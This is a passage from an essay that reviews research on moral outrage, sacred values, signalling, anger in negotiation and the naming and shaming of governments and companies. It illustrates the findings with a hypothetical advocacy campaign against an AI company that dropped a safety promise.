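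Political leaders reasoned in a similar way. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, told an interviewer in 2006 that Israel should first apologise for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, and that the two sides could then talk about negotiating the right of return. The former Israeli general Isaac Ben Israel said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. *What Sustains Wars*, a later article from this line of research, warns that material punishments, like material incentives, could backfire against devoted adversaries.

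Ginges and colleagues studied values that people had held for years, and did not test whether condemnation can make an ordinary issue sacred. In the experiments on moral messages, people's convictions about hiring software did become slightly stronger, but they were still far from a settler's attachment to the land. A campaign would probably have to last a long time, or draw on a value that people already hold sacred, to produce a similar attachment.

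If it did, the company might make things worse by offering money. Suppose the group has convinced thousands of people that dropping the safety promise was a betrayal, and the company offers $10 million for independent safety research. Supporters who would once have welcomed the money may now see it as a bribe. They might respond better if the company admitted it was wrong to drop the promise, even though an admission would fund no research. The executives may have sacred values too. An executive who believes that a careful company has a duty to stay ahead of reckless ones could be just as offended if asked to trade that duty for better publicity.

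Indignation can also make people want the other side to lose. *Concessions for Concession's Sake* reports survey experiments with Jewish Israelis and with Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. The researchers kept the terms of a settlement the same but varied whether they described it as a negotiating defeat for one side. The description strongly affected approval only when the researchers had first made respondents indignant. The advocacy group's supporters might similarly reject terms that would have satisfied them a month earlier, because the company does not seem to have lost.

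### Appealing to the listener's own values

Campaigners can also make a moral case without scolding anyone, by arguing from values the audience already holds, which psychologists call moral reframing. In 2015, Feinberg and Willer changed some American conservatives' opinions of same-sex marriage by describing same-sex couples as "proud and patriotic Americans". Voelkel and Feinberg applied the technique to elections in *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates* (2018). The advocacy group might tell a legislator who worries about national security that unreliable safety promises leave the country exposed, without mentioning betrayal.

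The evidence for reframing is mixed. Kodapanakkal and colleagues predicted that people in their surveillance experiment would respond best to the message that matched their main concern, whether harm or liberty. Instead, every message persuaded people regardless of their concerns. *Framing Morality*, a systematic review of 57 experiments from 34 publications, found more support for reframing. In many of the studies, liberals responded better to "individualizing" appeals, which concern care and fairness, and conservatives to "binding" ones, which concern values such as loyalty and authority. But practical appeals often worked at least as well as moral ones, especially on issues that people did not see as particularly moral.

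Like other moral arguments, reframing may also lead people to treat an issue as a matter of principle. A conservative who comes to support same-sex marriage out of patriotism may then be no easier to bargain with than before. Kodapanakkal and colleagues recommend checking for this side effect before using reframing to bring opponents together.

### Backfire or no effect

Critics of outrage often say that it backfires when the evidence shows only that it had no effect on opponents. This matters to campaigners because a message that doesn't sway opponents may still be worth sending for its effect on allies, while one that hardens opponents has to achieve more elsewhere to make up for the harm.

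Moral messages usually help a little. *Forced to Face the Truth*, by Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, combined more than 400 studies of moral reminders, messages that draw attention to moral concerns to encourage socially useful behaviour. The average effect was positive, at 0.24 on a scale much like Cohen's *d*, but 12% of the studies found a statistically significant backfire. If reminders never had any effect, the usual statistical test would produce such a result by chance in only about 2.5% of studies, so some of the backfires are probably real.

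Another meta-analysis, by Sylvia Xu and colleagues, found that moral appeals had a small positive effect on behaviour, and found no condition in which the average effect was negative. According to the University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026), appeals worked better when they stressed what was wrong with not complying, or mentioned that most other people complied. Pushy language weakened the effect, as reactance theory predicts, but did not reverse it. The two results are compatible, because a type of message can work on average and still backfire in particular studies. The backfires described in *Framing Morality* occurred among people who knew little about the issue or whose ideology made them resistant, which suggests where to expect others.

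Most of these messages were much gentler than a denunciation. Telling people that recycling is a duty, for example, is milder than naming them as polluters in a newspaper. The averages are therefore weak evidence of whether condemning a company will work or backfire. The accusation in Skurka's study is closer to a real denunciation, and it had no detectable effect on support for regulation, even among opponents. Skurka also cites a meta-analysis by the political scientist Alexander Coppock, which found no consistent evidence that political messages push opponents further away.

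The evidence that moralizing an issue does harm is stronger for bargaining than for opinion. Moral messages made people offer less in the compromise game even though the same messages had persuaded them, and offers of money increased opposition among Israelis and Palestinians who held absolute views. *How the Effects of Emphasizing Ethics are Examined* (2024), a review of 114 experiments, reports that researchers still debate whether moral language also divides whole societies.

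### When a movement wants people who won't compromise

Some campaigners would reply that unwillingness to compromise is an advantage. Kodapanakkal and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to persuade people and then entrench them in the new attitude if you think that attitude is morally correct. A campaigner against slavery, for example, did not want supporters who would settle for shorter working hours on the plantations. Moral conviction also makes people more likely to act, and a company will find it harder to divide a movement whose members cannot be bought off.

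This argument is strongest when a partial victory is worth little. Suppose complete success is worth 10 to a movement, a compromise is worth 6, and holding out and failing is worth nothing. Holding out is better only if the chance of complete success is above 60%. If the compromise is worth only 2, because half-measures would barely reduce the danger, a chance above 20% is enough. Two campaigners who agree about what the company owes the public could still disagree about whether to settle, because only one of them thinks the movement can win outright.

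Moral conviction may improve those odds by bringing more people into the campaign. But it also makes people less inclined to consider the odds, so they may refuse a good compromise even when their chance of winning is 10%. The company's defenders may be just as convinced that they are right. If neither side gives way, the existing policy stays in force. In the AI example that is the company's new policy, so the company would get what it wanted.

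## Whether outrage is still informative when it is cheap or rewarded

A movement that wants committed supporters needs to know which of the people condemning its opponents will stand by it later. Their angry posts may not help much, because such a post takes a minute to write and may win its author more approval than a calm one. If people who care about the cause and people who don't can both gain by posting it, observers learn little from it about who cares.

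### How cheap is too cheap

In the earlier trust example, Choosers could no longer rely on punishers when the share of exploiters who found punishing easy rose from 10% to 30%. The turning point is 20%, where a Chooser's gains from trustworthy punishers equal her losses to exploiters.

But punishment can still be informative when it is easy. Suppose 50 of every hundred Signallers are trustworthy and 50 are exploiters, and punishing becomes so easy that 80% of the trustworthy people and 30% of the exploiters do it. Accepting punishers would then bring 40 × 2 − 15 × 4 = 20 per hundred Signallers, or +0.2 each, the same as in the original example. With these payoffs, the signal works as long as trustworthy people punish more than twice as often as exploiters. If everybody punishes, it carries no information, because choosing a punisher is the same as choosing at random.

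Outrage that is easy to express can therefore still be informative if the people who stay silent are those who don't care about the issue, or who have broken the same rule and fear exposure. But if someone stays silent because she hates quarrels, observers may wrongly conclude that she is indifferent or guilty.

### Attacking people who haven't paid

Outrage can also be credible because the speaker has already made a sacrifice. Someone who complains about people secretly eating during a fast implies that she has kept the fast herself. In *Runaway signals*, Lie-Panis and Dessalles (2023) use game theory to model this kind of outrage, which they call a second-order signal because it draws attention to someone else's failure to signal.

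Suppose members of a movement can publicly pledge never to work for an AI company, which is a smaller sacrifice for more committed members. Other people look for someone to follow among those they have noticed pledging, and each follower is worth *s* to the person followed. If a share π of the members pledge, each of them gets 1/π followers on average, worth *s*/π. Suppose a follower is worth 1 and the least committed member's sacrifice is 2. If everyone pledged, each would gain only 1, so the least committed would do better not to pledge. Others can therefore infer that a member who pledges is not among the least committed.

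Now let people who have pledged condemn those who haven't, at a cost of *c*₂. Condemning makes their own pledge easier to notice, and each target loses *h*. Condemners make up a share π of the movement and potential targets make up 1 − π, so a member who stays out loses π*h*/(1 − π) on average. Pledging and condemning is therefore worth

*s*/π + π*h*/(1 − π)

The first part is the value of the followers gained, which falls as more members pledge. The second is the condemnation avoided, which rises as more members pledge because more condemners share fewer targets. The total is at least *s* + 2√(*hs*). If that exceeds what the least committed member would give up by pledging and condemning, everyone does both.

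Suppose condemning lowers a member's payoff by 0.2, so that the least committed member would give up 2.2 in total by joining. If condemnation does its target 1 unit of harm, joining is always worth at least 3, so the pledge spreads to the whole movement. If it does only 0.04 units of harm, joining may be worth as little as 1.4, and the pledge can stop spreading before it reaches the least committed member.

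Once everyone has pledged, observers learn nothing from a pledge, and it attracts no extra followers. Yet nobody can safely drop it, because the first to do so would be the obvious target. Members also have a reason to keep condemning. In the model, when people can't find anyone who has refused to pledge, they attack those whose pledge they haven't noticed, so a member who says nothing risks looking disloyal. If others notice 50% of silent members' pledges and 80% of outspoken members', condemning remains worthwhile at any cost below 1.5.

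The most committed members can no longer stand out, so they have a motive to invent a stricter test, such as refusing to attend any event that an AI company sponsors. The new test spreads if the extra sacrifice is below the same limit as before, and the process can then repeat. In a simulation with four levels of sacrifice, the simulated people ended up at the highest level when followers were valuable enough and condemnation harmful enough. Lie-Panis and Dessalles expect escalation in real groups to stop eventually, because each further step means giving up something more important.

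Even if everyone is sincere, the model predicts that movements will use loyalty tests that people clearly pass or fail, such as signing a pledge, because it is hard to denounce someone for volunteering slightly fewer hours than you do. Much of the outrage should fall on insiders, including those who have merely kept quiet. A researcher who shares all the movement's aims could become a target by having lunch with the company's executives. The tests should also be harshest where members have the most to lose from condemnation, perhaps because their friends and jobs are all within the movement.

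The model can't show that outrage is honest when it is easy to express, however, because in the model only people who have made the sacrifice can express outrage. In reality, someone can denounce colleagues for taking company money while taking it himself. Lie-Panis and Dessalles acknowledge that hypocrites must suffer enough when exposed for outrage to stay honest, and that how much they suffer varies a good deal. They also say that the model needs additions to explain why many compulsory displays never become extreme.

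### What likes teach people

Social media shows people how many others approve of what they post, a reward that members of a small group would seldom get so quickly. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues examined whether such rewards teach people to express more outrage. They trained a program on 26,000 tweets to recognise outrage roughly as reliably as expert readers, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Some had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. The others, who were generally less political, had tweeted about United Airlines after it had a passenger dragged off an overbooked plane.

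When someone's outraged tweets drew twice as many likes and shares as usual, that person expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The researchers controlled for how often the person tweeted, how many followers they had and the feedback on their other tweets. The effect is small but could build up over months. People in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, regardless of their own politics, and feedback affected them less. They may already have learned from their feeds what others in their network expected.

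These records can't show that likes cause outrage, and people who enjoy outrage may choose angrier networks. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each in a simulated Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. They were told to collect as many likes as they could. Those who had seen a mostly outraged feed chose the outraged tweet first by about five to one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants chose them more often as they went on, even after a neutral feed. In the second, participants who had seen a neutral feed got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those.

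The experiments show that people can learn which tone pleases an audience, though this is unsurprising because pleasing it was their task. Still, together with the Twitter records, they give observers a reason to discount some of the outrage they see. Two equally committed people may sound very different because one has spent years among followers who reward anger. Brady and colleagues measured only what people wrote, so we can't tell from their work whether the people who wrote angrier tweets also felt angrier.

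### How angry are the people who post?

Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023) describes a later study by Brady and another team. They asked people who had tweeted about American politics within the previous 15 minutes how outraged and how happy they had been when they posted. Then 650 other people read the tweets and guessed how the writers had felt. These readers generally guessed more outrage than the writers had reported, but judged their happiness more accurately.

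The researchers also showed different participants artificial newsfeeds made up of either more outraged or more neutral tweets. Those who saw the outraged feed thought the platform's users were angrier in general, basing this on a few especially furious tweets. They also rated new outraged tweets as more socially appropriate. According to Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, such feeds also led people to see the groups involved as more hostile and ideologically extreme. Carriere found that a data-processing error had duplicated some observations in the first three of the five studies, but all the reported effects remained after he corrected it.

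Readers might overestimate outrage because authors exaggerate it or because readers misread it. In an interview carried by Nordot, Brady said the team's initial data suggest that exaggeration can't fully explain the overestimate, but that they hadn't designed the study to separate the two causes. Authors' reports of their own outrage may also be slightly low, since venting in a post could leave someone calmer 15 minutes later.

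The consequences of overestimating anger depend on whether outrage is treated as a signal or a coordination device. A donor who takes an angry post as proof of deep feeling will overrate the author's commitment. But a legislator who overestimates her colleagues' anger could be persuaded to sign a protest letter, and the protest will still succeed if enough of them make the same mistake. If too few do, she may trust the next angry campaign less.

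People don't always trust displays of emotion. In *Emotions on Our Screens*, Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov (2026) ran six experiments on how people react to strangers' emotions about climate change. Nearly 6,400 participants saw simulated news reports, text messages and TikTok posts, according to Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas*. They rated comments that expressed fear or sadness as less authentic and less appropriate than more neutral ones, even when they agreed with the speaker. They were especially sceptical of TikTok screenshots that showed a sad face. Andrews said that people tended to see the emotion as manipulative.

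The two sets of findings are compatible, although fear and sadness differ from outrage, and a screenshot differs from a video in which viewers can hear a voice break. A reader may believe that an angry author is furious and still suspect her of playing it up for an audience. Participants in the study by Andrews and colleagues were sceptical of the speaker but remained as worried about climate change as before. The director of an advocacy group who weeps on camera could therefore damage her own credibility without weakening public concern about AI.

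### Condemning without checking

A condemnation can also be evidence about the target, if the condemner has looked into the facts. In 2022, 38 Harvard professors signed an open letter condemning the university for sanctioning a colleague accused of sexual harassment. After more details came out, 35 of them withdrew their signatures and admitted they had lacked full information. Jordan and Kteily (2023), in *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking*, cite this case and ask whether concern for reputation encourages people to condemn without checking the facts.

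An audience could lead people to punish without checking the facts in two ways. It could encourage more people to punish, including some who don't bother to check. Or people could skip the checking on purpose, because someone who condemns without hesitation looks more devoted to the cause. Only in the second case would failing to check improve a person's reputation in itself.

The researchers tested this in four studies with 10,343 Americans, using real petitions matched to participants' politics. Democrats saw a petition to fire either a professor over tweets about race or the Los Angeles police chief over a remark about George Floyd's death. Republicans saw one asking Amazon to remove "Blue Lives Murder" merchandise. Before deciding whether to sign, participants could read news articles presenting the opposing view.

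In the first study, people rated signers and non-signers from their own party on a 100-point scale of overall impression. Democrats rated signers 24 points higher than non-signers, and Republicans rated them 22 points higher. But both groups rated signers lower if they had spent little time on opposing views rather than more, by 10 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans. The hasty signers seemed slightly more loyal to the cause, but also less fair and less competent. Strong partisans minded the haste less, and strong Republicans showed no clear preference. In the second study, Democrats still preferred signers who had considered the other side, even when given reasons to doubt a signer's loyalty.

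People deciding whether to sign seemed to expect this. In one study, they knew that a strong supporter of their party would decide how much money to share with them. When the supporter would also learn whether they had signed, the share of Democrats who signed rose from 19% to 30%, and the share who signed without opening an opposing article rose from 10% to 16%. Among Republicans, signing rose from 15% to 25%, and signing without opening the article rose from 12% to 20%. Careful and careless signing therefore increased in about the same proportion, and about half of Democratic signers and four-fifths of Republican signers had not opened the article, with or without an audience.

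More people opened an article when the other person would also learn how long they had spent on opposing views. The share rose from 41% to 49% among Democrats and from 15% to 28% among Republicans. The rate of signing without looking did not clearly change. Opening a link is a low standard of care, and some people may have skimmed an article only to look thoughtful. *Punitive but Discerning* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, found that an audience can encourage punishment in ambiguous cases, but encourages it at least as much when the target clearly deserves it.

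An observer should therefore be wary of treating the number of signatures as evidence that the target did wrong, since many signers may have read only the petition. The signatures can still show which side people are on. The advocacy group could make its condemnation more informative by publishing the company's explanation next to its criticism, and this evidence suggests that most of its supporters would not consider doing so disloyal.

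### Real anger, chosen audience

*Beyond Moral Outrage* (Rotman, Weber and colleagues, 2025) found that public outrage can be sincere and a performance at the same time. In one of its studies, about 200 people picked tweets from a list according to whether they and their friends would find them offensive, then rated how likely they would be to condemn each one on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.54 for tweets that offended both them and their friends, 3.84 for tweets that offended only them, 2.68 for tweets that offended only their friends, and 2.47 for tweets that offended neither. Friends' opinions noticeably raised the ratings when participants were offended themselves, but had little effect when they weren't.

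In another study, in October 2016, 220 people who planned to vote for Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump read an article implying that one of the candidates had called people on welfare "deadbeats". They then said how likely they would be to send that candidate a critical tweet. When their followers would see the tweet, they were more willing to condemn the opposing candidate than their own, though the difference was only marginal among Clinton's supporters. When only the candidate would see it, there was no clear difference.

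Jordan and Rand found that reputation affects outrage even when nobody is watching. But people may keep a general habit of outrage in private and still consider who is listening before they speak, so observers should be careful about what they conclude from silence. An engineer who says nothing about her company's broken promise may be as angry as the critics outside, but surrounded by colleagues who would take offence.

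### Does it matter if people are showing off?

In *Moral Grandstanding as a Threat to Free Expression*, Tosi and Warmke (2021) define grandstanding as the use of moral talk for self-promotion. They argue that it makes people less likely to challenge popular views and makes it harder to change one's mind. A grandstander may pile on by repeating others' criticism, or ramp up by making a stronger claim than the last speaker. If one critic calls a company careless and the next calls it criminal, the third has to make a harsher accusation or seem lukewarm. The runaway model describes a similar escalation, but one that requires larger sacrifices rather than just stronger words.

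Their objection depends on their view that the main purpose of moral talk is to improve people's moral beliefs or to improve the world morally, which the philosopher Neil Levy quotes in his essay *Is virtue signalling a perversion of morality?* (2019). On that view, grandstanders divert attention from the problem to themselves. Levy replies that showing commitment to a norm is a central and legitimate purpose of moral talk. Shoemaker and Vargas see showing such commitment as the function of blame.

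Evan Westra has also defended virtue signalling as a help to moral progress. *Natural Born Jerks?* (Westra and Kelly, 2024) argues that it can improve the signaller too. Someone may start criticising cruelty to animals because his friends admire it. His friends then expect him to behave accordingly, and with their support he may come to care about it himself. Fanciullo and Hill respond in *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?* that virtue signalling helps public moral discussion only so far as it is a case of a broader practice they call norm signalling. If they are right, the benefits that Levy and Westra describe don't depend on anyone trying to look good, so a person could do the same good by simply saying "we don't break promises here".

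This dispute is mostly about whether showing off is bad, not whether it is informative. In the 2016 trust model, Signallers punish partly because they want to be chosen, and the signal is still accurate. If a vain campaigner would go to prison for her cause, she is telling the truth when she boasts about her commitment. Grandstanding weakens the signal only if people who want applause are less likely than other condemners to act on what they say. Even then, if there are only a few such people, most condemnations would still be worth believing.

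### What condemners do afterwards

We could settle whether outrage is still informative by observing whether people who condemn a company go on to sacrifice more for the cause than similar people who don't. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people are committed, meaning they would give up something substantial for the cause. If 60% of them and 30% of everyone else condemn the company, a third of the 360 condemners are committed, compared with an eighth of those who stay silent. But if the prospect of applause leads 60% of the others to condemn it too, a fifth of each group is committed, and an observer learns nothing about commitment from who spoke.

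There is some evidence that anger goes with sacrifice. Political Science Now's *Feeling the 2020 Election* summarises research linking anger to demanding forms of participation, such as voting, protesting and donating, and enthusiasm to easier ones, such as putting up a yard sign. But that research concerns anger people feel, and those who express outrage online may not feel it to the same degree. Petition signatures under angry posts don't resolve this doubt, because they mostly show what readers do.

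Rotman and colleagues came closer by having participants make a real choice. They showed some participants an insulting tweet about Donald Trump from McDonald's account, which a hacker had in fact posted, and asked how likely they would be to condemn it. Everyone then chose a $25 gift card from McDonald's or one of three rival chains, knowing that one participant would receive the card they chose. People more willing to condemn the tweet were slightly more likely to avoid McDonald's, but the correlation was only 0.13 and could plausibly be due to chance. Choosing a Burger King card instead is also a small sacrifice. In a further study, the researchers report that condemners avoided a brand even when this meant giving up a saving.

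A link between condemnation and later sacrifice could arise because speaking out makes people more committed, since people like to act consistently with what they have said. Outrage would then commit the speaker even if it revealed little about their earlier character. An experiment could test whether speaking out creates commitment or only reveals it by giving some randomly chosen participants the chance to condemn a company publicly, and later asking all participants for an anonymous donation. If it creates commitment, the group given the chance should donate more on average. If it only reveals commitment, the two groups should donate the same on average, but condemners should donate more than the others in their group.

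The donation has to be anonymous because a public sacrifice can itself become a loyalty test. In the AI example, engineers who denounce the company and then turn down jobs there give some evidence that they meant it. If their whole profession would shun anyone who accepted, their refusals would be weaker evidence, and a private gift to safety research might be stronger evidence.

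## Whether the condemned give way or dig in

An engineer who turns down a well-paid job in protest shows that her anger is sincere, but the company may still keep its policy. Schelling's theory predicts that executives will sometimes give way to a critic who cannot back down, while sceptics expect them to resist. Psychologists have tested both predictions in laboratory bargaining experiments. Other researchers have studied how governments and companies respond to public criticism. More is at stake in these cases, but it is harder to tell what the criticism caused.

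### Conceding to an angry buyer

*Emotion in social conflict* (Van Kleef, 2004) describes an experiment that Van Kleef ran with De Dreu and Manstead, in which 128 students each tried to sell a consignment of mobile phones. They bargained by computer over the price, the warranty and the service contract, and could score up to 760 points. Points improved their chance of winning a lottery, but only if they reached a deal. The buyer was a program that made the same offers to everyone. After three of the six rounds, the students read a note about the buyer's intentions, which the buyer supposedly didn't know they could see. Some notes expressed anger, with a line such as "This offer makes me really angry", some expressed happiness, and some expressed no emotion.

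Students with an angry buyer demanded 490 points on average, compared with 540 for those whose buyer showed no emotion and 553 for those with a happy buyer. The gap between the last two groups could be due to chance. An angry buyer made students angrier too, by their own report, but they still gave way. They did so despite having the worst impression of their buyer, 1.68 on a five-point scale against 2.75 for an unemotional one.

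A second experiment suggests that they did so out of caution. According to the journal article, *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004), students used the buyer's anger to judge the least the buyer would accept, and adjusted their demands accordingly. Anger made no difference when the buyer was already making large concessions, presumably because the students then had little fear of losing the deal.

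This supports the idea that anger makes a refusal to go further believable, but the experiment favoured the angry party more than a public dispute would. Nobody was watching, so the students could concede without losing face. They also thought the anger they saw was a private feeling, so they had little reason to suspect a bluff. And the buyer was angry about an offer, without accusing them of anything. In another computer negotiation, with 87 participants, anger at the opponent's behaviour won larger concessions than happiness did, while anger at the opponent as a person won smaller ones. That fits the earlier argument that attacking someone's character leaves them no way to end the complaint.

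### Whether the target can walk away

Suppose a seller gets 80 by giving way to an angry buyer. If he holds firm, there is a 50% chance that he gets 100 and a 50% chance that the buyer leaves. With no other buyer, holding firm brings him 50 on average, so he gives way. If another buyer would pay him 70, holding firm brings him 85 on average (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70), so he holds firm, although he finds the anger just as convincing.

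Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006), in *Get mad and get more than even*, tested this prediction in two experiments. One used a written scenario, and in the other, pairs negotiated face to face after one person was advised to show either anger or no emotion. In both, people with poor alternatives conceded more to an angry opponent. They seem to have taken the anger as a sign of toughness, which matters only to someone who needs the deal.

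People who don't need the deal may leave. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) argue that researchers have neglected this response, noting that negotiators report less desire to deal again with someone who has been angry with them. When three or more parties try to form a coalition, the others can leave the angry one out, as participants did in the experiments in *Get Angry, Get Out*.

In *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution*, Friedman, Anderson and colleagues (2004) found a similar pattern among people with their own money and reputations at stake. They examined 355 disputes between eBay users who had asked for an online mediator and measured the percentage of angry words, such as "hate", in each side's opening comments. The parties settled 42% of the disputes. Angry complaints tended to draw angry replies, and angry replies made a settlement less likely.

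The effect depended on the reputation of the person accused. For someone with no bad feedback, the researchers' estimates imply that one extra angry word per hundred in the complaint lowered the odds of a settlement by about 60%. For someone whose feedback was already poor, anger had no clear effect. Friedman and colleagues had expected anger to help in these cases, on the theory that people with bad reputations could not risk another bad rating. They acknowledge another explanation, that these people may have known they were partly to blame.

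An AI company needs almost nothing from an advocacy group, so this evidence suggests it can safely ignore the group's anger. But it does need engineers, customers and the tolerance of legislators. The anger should therefore matter to executives mainly when they think some of those people share it.

### Faked anger and excessive anger

Faking anger, as lawyers and salesmen sometimes do, can lead an opponent to demand more. In *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*, Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013) found that people who negotiated face to face with someone faking anger demanded more than people whose opponent showed no emotion. In a second experiment, participants watched a video of a man who wanted to buy a used car. According to Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool—If It's Real*, those who saw him feeling real anger thought he was tough and asked the lowest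 price. Those who saw him faking it distrusted him and asked more than those who saw him calm.

An advocacy group's statement usually goes through several drafts, and executives at the company it condemns know that the group's donors will read it too. The executives may attribute some of the anger to fundraising, even if the staff who wrote the statement are furious. A private phone call from a researcher who has worked with the company for years might convince them more.

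Intense anger can also be less effective than moderate anger. In *Everything in moderation* (2018), Adam and Brett found that moderate anger won larger concessions than no anger because it seemed tough, but intense anger won smaller concessions than moderate anger because people thought it inappropriate. A 2018 news release from Rice University, where Adam worked, adds that expressing anger left the other side feeling worse about the relationship.

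People differ on when anger is inappropriate. ScienceBlog describes experiments in which Asian and Asian American participants conceded less to an angry opponent than to an unemotional one, but conceded more when the experimenters said that showing anger was acceptable in the study. European Americans became less willing to concede when told that it was unacceptable. By the same reasoning, executives may take a furious statement as a warning in an industry where public rows are common, but as a breach of manners in one where critics and developers attend the same conferences.

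### What happens after the deal

In most of these experiments, the two sides never met again. Van Kleef and De Dreu (2010), in *Longer-term consequences of anger expression in negotiation*, had 74 students negotiate twice, with angry messages only in the first negotiation. Students who met the same partner again demanded 32.1 points out of 50 if that partner had been angry and 38.3 if not. Those who met a new partner demanded about 36 either way. The students expected a formerly angry partner to be tough and didn't try to get even, though they thought worse of that partner. They couldn't choose their partner, and someone who could might have avoided the angry one. In a second experiment, apologising for the anger repaired some of the bad impression. Cooperative people became accommodating after the apology, but more selfish people competed harder.

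A target can also agree to a demand and then meet it poorly. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (Campagna et al., 2016) reports four studies in which faking anger gained little, made the other side genuinely angry and did lasting damage to trust.

Jang and Bottom, in *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, paired 66 people acting as software buyers with 66 acting as sellers, all playing for cash. Some buyers were told to send angry messages and could earn up to $2.50 extra if the seller found them convincing. Their anger won no detectable concessions. After agreeing on a contract, each seller privately decided how much to spend on making the project succeed. Sellers who perceived more anger thought the buyer was less well-meaning, and sellers who thought this spent less.

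Telling buyers to be angry had no clear effect on sellers' spending, perhaps because many buyers barely followed the instruction. The evidence therefore comes from comparing sellers who noticed different amounts of anger, and a suspicious seller might both notice more anger and spend less for other reasons. If the finding is right, it matters a good deal for safety promises, because outsiders have trouble checking how carefully a company carries them out. A company that restores its promise under pressure could still assign two junior employees to the safety tests and give them a week.

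Jang and Bottom also asked 125 students to choose between imaginary negotiations. The choices implied that the students disliked sending angry messages as much as losing about 27,000 points, although only 15,000 were at stake. If most people dislike expressing anger to someone in private, those who do it anyway probably have a strong reason. When an angry post wins applause from followers, its target has less reason to draw that conclusion.

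### How well the experiments hold up

The 2004 finding has held up so far. FORRT's *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one direct repeat of the study, by Pollmann and colleagues in 2017. They found nearly the same pattern and judged the effect robust and medium-sized. A meta-analysis of 64 studies from three decades also found that negative emotions generally increase the other side's concessions and reduce its trust.

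The claim that anger backfires against people with little to lose has held up less well in replications. In 2008, van Dijk and colleagues reported that bargainers offered fewer chips to an angry partner than to a happy one when a rejected offer would do the bargainers little harm. *Many Labs 5*, a large replication project, found an effect one-ninth as large, which was statistically significant under only one of three procedures. FORRT's *A social functional approach to emotions in bargaining* lists two further attempts as failures. People with little to lose may therefore ignore anger more often than they retaliate, so it is again safer to predict that anger will have no effect than that it will backfire.

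Jang and Bottom point to a weakness in the research as a whole, citing a review of 142 studies. In 85% of the studies, one of the bargainers was a computer program or an actor, and only 6% tied people's pay directly to the result. Giving up points in a game to placate somebody unpleasant is much easier than giving up a year's revenue. Only 20% of the studies looked at any dealings after the bargaining ended.

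Anger may not be the best way to seem tough. Margaret Neale, who worked with Sinaceur on a comparison of anger and threats, said that anger "isn't as effective as a simple threat" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2012). The advocacy group could calmly announce that, unless the company restores its promise by June, the group will advise graduates not to work there. The executives would then know what will happen and how to prevent it, without guessing from the group's tone.

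### Governments named for abuses

Human rights organisations have few ways to force governments to change, so they rely heavily on "naming and shaming", or publicising abuses in the hope that embarrassment will stop them. The political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton tested this in *Sticks and Stones* (2008) by comparing how governments in 145 countries behaved after criticism by the United Nations, human rights organisations and the news media from 1975 to 2000. Governments often improved political rights, for instance by holding elections, but killings and torture frequently continued and sometimes increased.

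Hafner-Burton gives two explanations. One is that some improvements are easier than others. A president can call an election within months but may have little control over what police officers do in distant prisons. The other is that a government may use violence to cancel out a reform, for example by allowing an election to please its critics but frightening opposition voters away from the polls. A campaigner who looked only at the election would overestimate what the shaming achieved.

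A company can make the same kind of exchange. It might answer a complaint about a dropped promise by publishing longer safety reports, which are easy to produce, while continuing to train the system that worried its critics. Whether that counts as giving way depends on what the critics asked for.

### Criticism from rivals and from friends

Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that a government's response to criticism depends on its relationship with the critic. A president who frees a prisoner because a hostile country demanded it seems to be taking orders from an enemy, and he may become more popular at home by refusing. The rival can gain even if the prisoner stays in jail, because the criticism damages the president's standing abroad. Rivals therefore have reason to criticise often, whether or not they expect results.

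An ally's criticism is harder to dismiss as malice, and the target wants to keep the ally's help. But the ally also values the relationship and usually prefers to say nothing. On Terman's account, the criticism most likely to work is therefore also the rarest. Some of the evidence comes from the Universal Periodic Review, in which United Nations members make recommendations about one another's human rights records. States go easier on their partners, but they are also more likely to accept their partners' recommendations. Accepting a recommendation only states an intention, so this is stronger evidence about how governments respond diplomatically than about whether they change how they treat people.

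Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2022) studied citizens and found less difference between criticism from friends and criticism from others. They ran survey experiments with national samples of Americans on the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. The treaty relies on social pressure because it has no penalties for countries that miss their targets. Foreign criticism made Americans more supportive of keeping the commitment, and criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries. Democrats responded more than Republicans did.

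Criticism worked best when the United States had partly kept its commitment, and less well when it had kept all of it or done nothing. People may disapprove of complete inaction without any prompting from abroad. Even when the government had partly complied, it could weaken the effect of criticism by responding with a justification. The experiments measured public opinion, which puts pressure on a government but doesn't decide what it does. Still, they are evidence against the idea that outside criticism always rallies people behind their leaders. Similarly, a company's executives could resent a denunciation that persuades some of their staff.

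In the AI example, a rival's employees are poor messengers because the executives will assume they want the company's business. A group that has said for years that the company should not exist is also a poor messenger. A university that trains many of the company's engineers would be harder to dismiss, but it could lose research grants by speaking out.

### Companies under boycott

Consumer boycotts rarely need to cut sales sharply to worry a company. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American corporations between 1990 and 2005 in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008). Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew a lot of media attention and when their reputation was already declining. Managers seem to have feared bad publicity when it would do the most harm, much as the theory about badly rated eBay users suggests.

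Some companies tried to divert attention from the boycott. Mary-Hunter McDonnell and King examined 221 boycotts from the same period in *Keeping up Appearances* (2013) and found that companies made more public claims about their good works after a boycott began. The increase was larger when the boycott attracted more attention and when the company had a better reputation. A campaigner may mistake a new charitable programme for the start of a concession when the company is offering it instead of one.

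### Why a good reputation attracts campaigns

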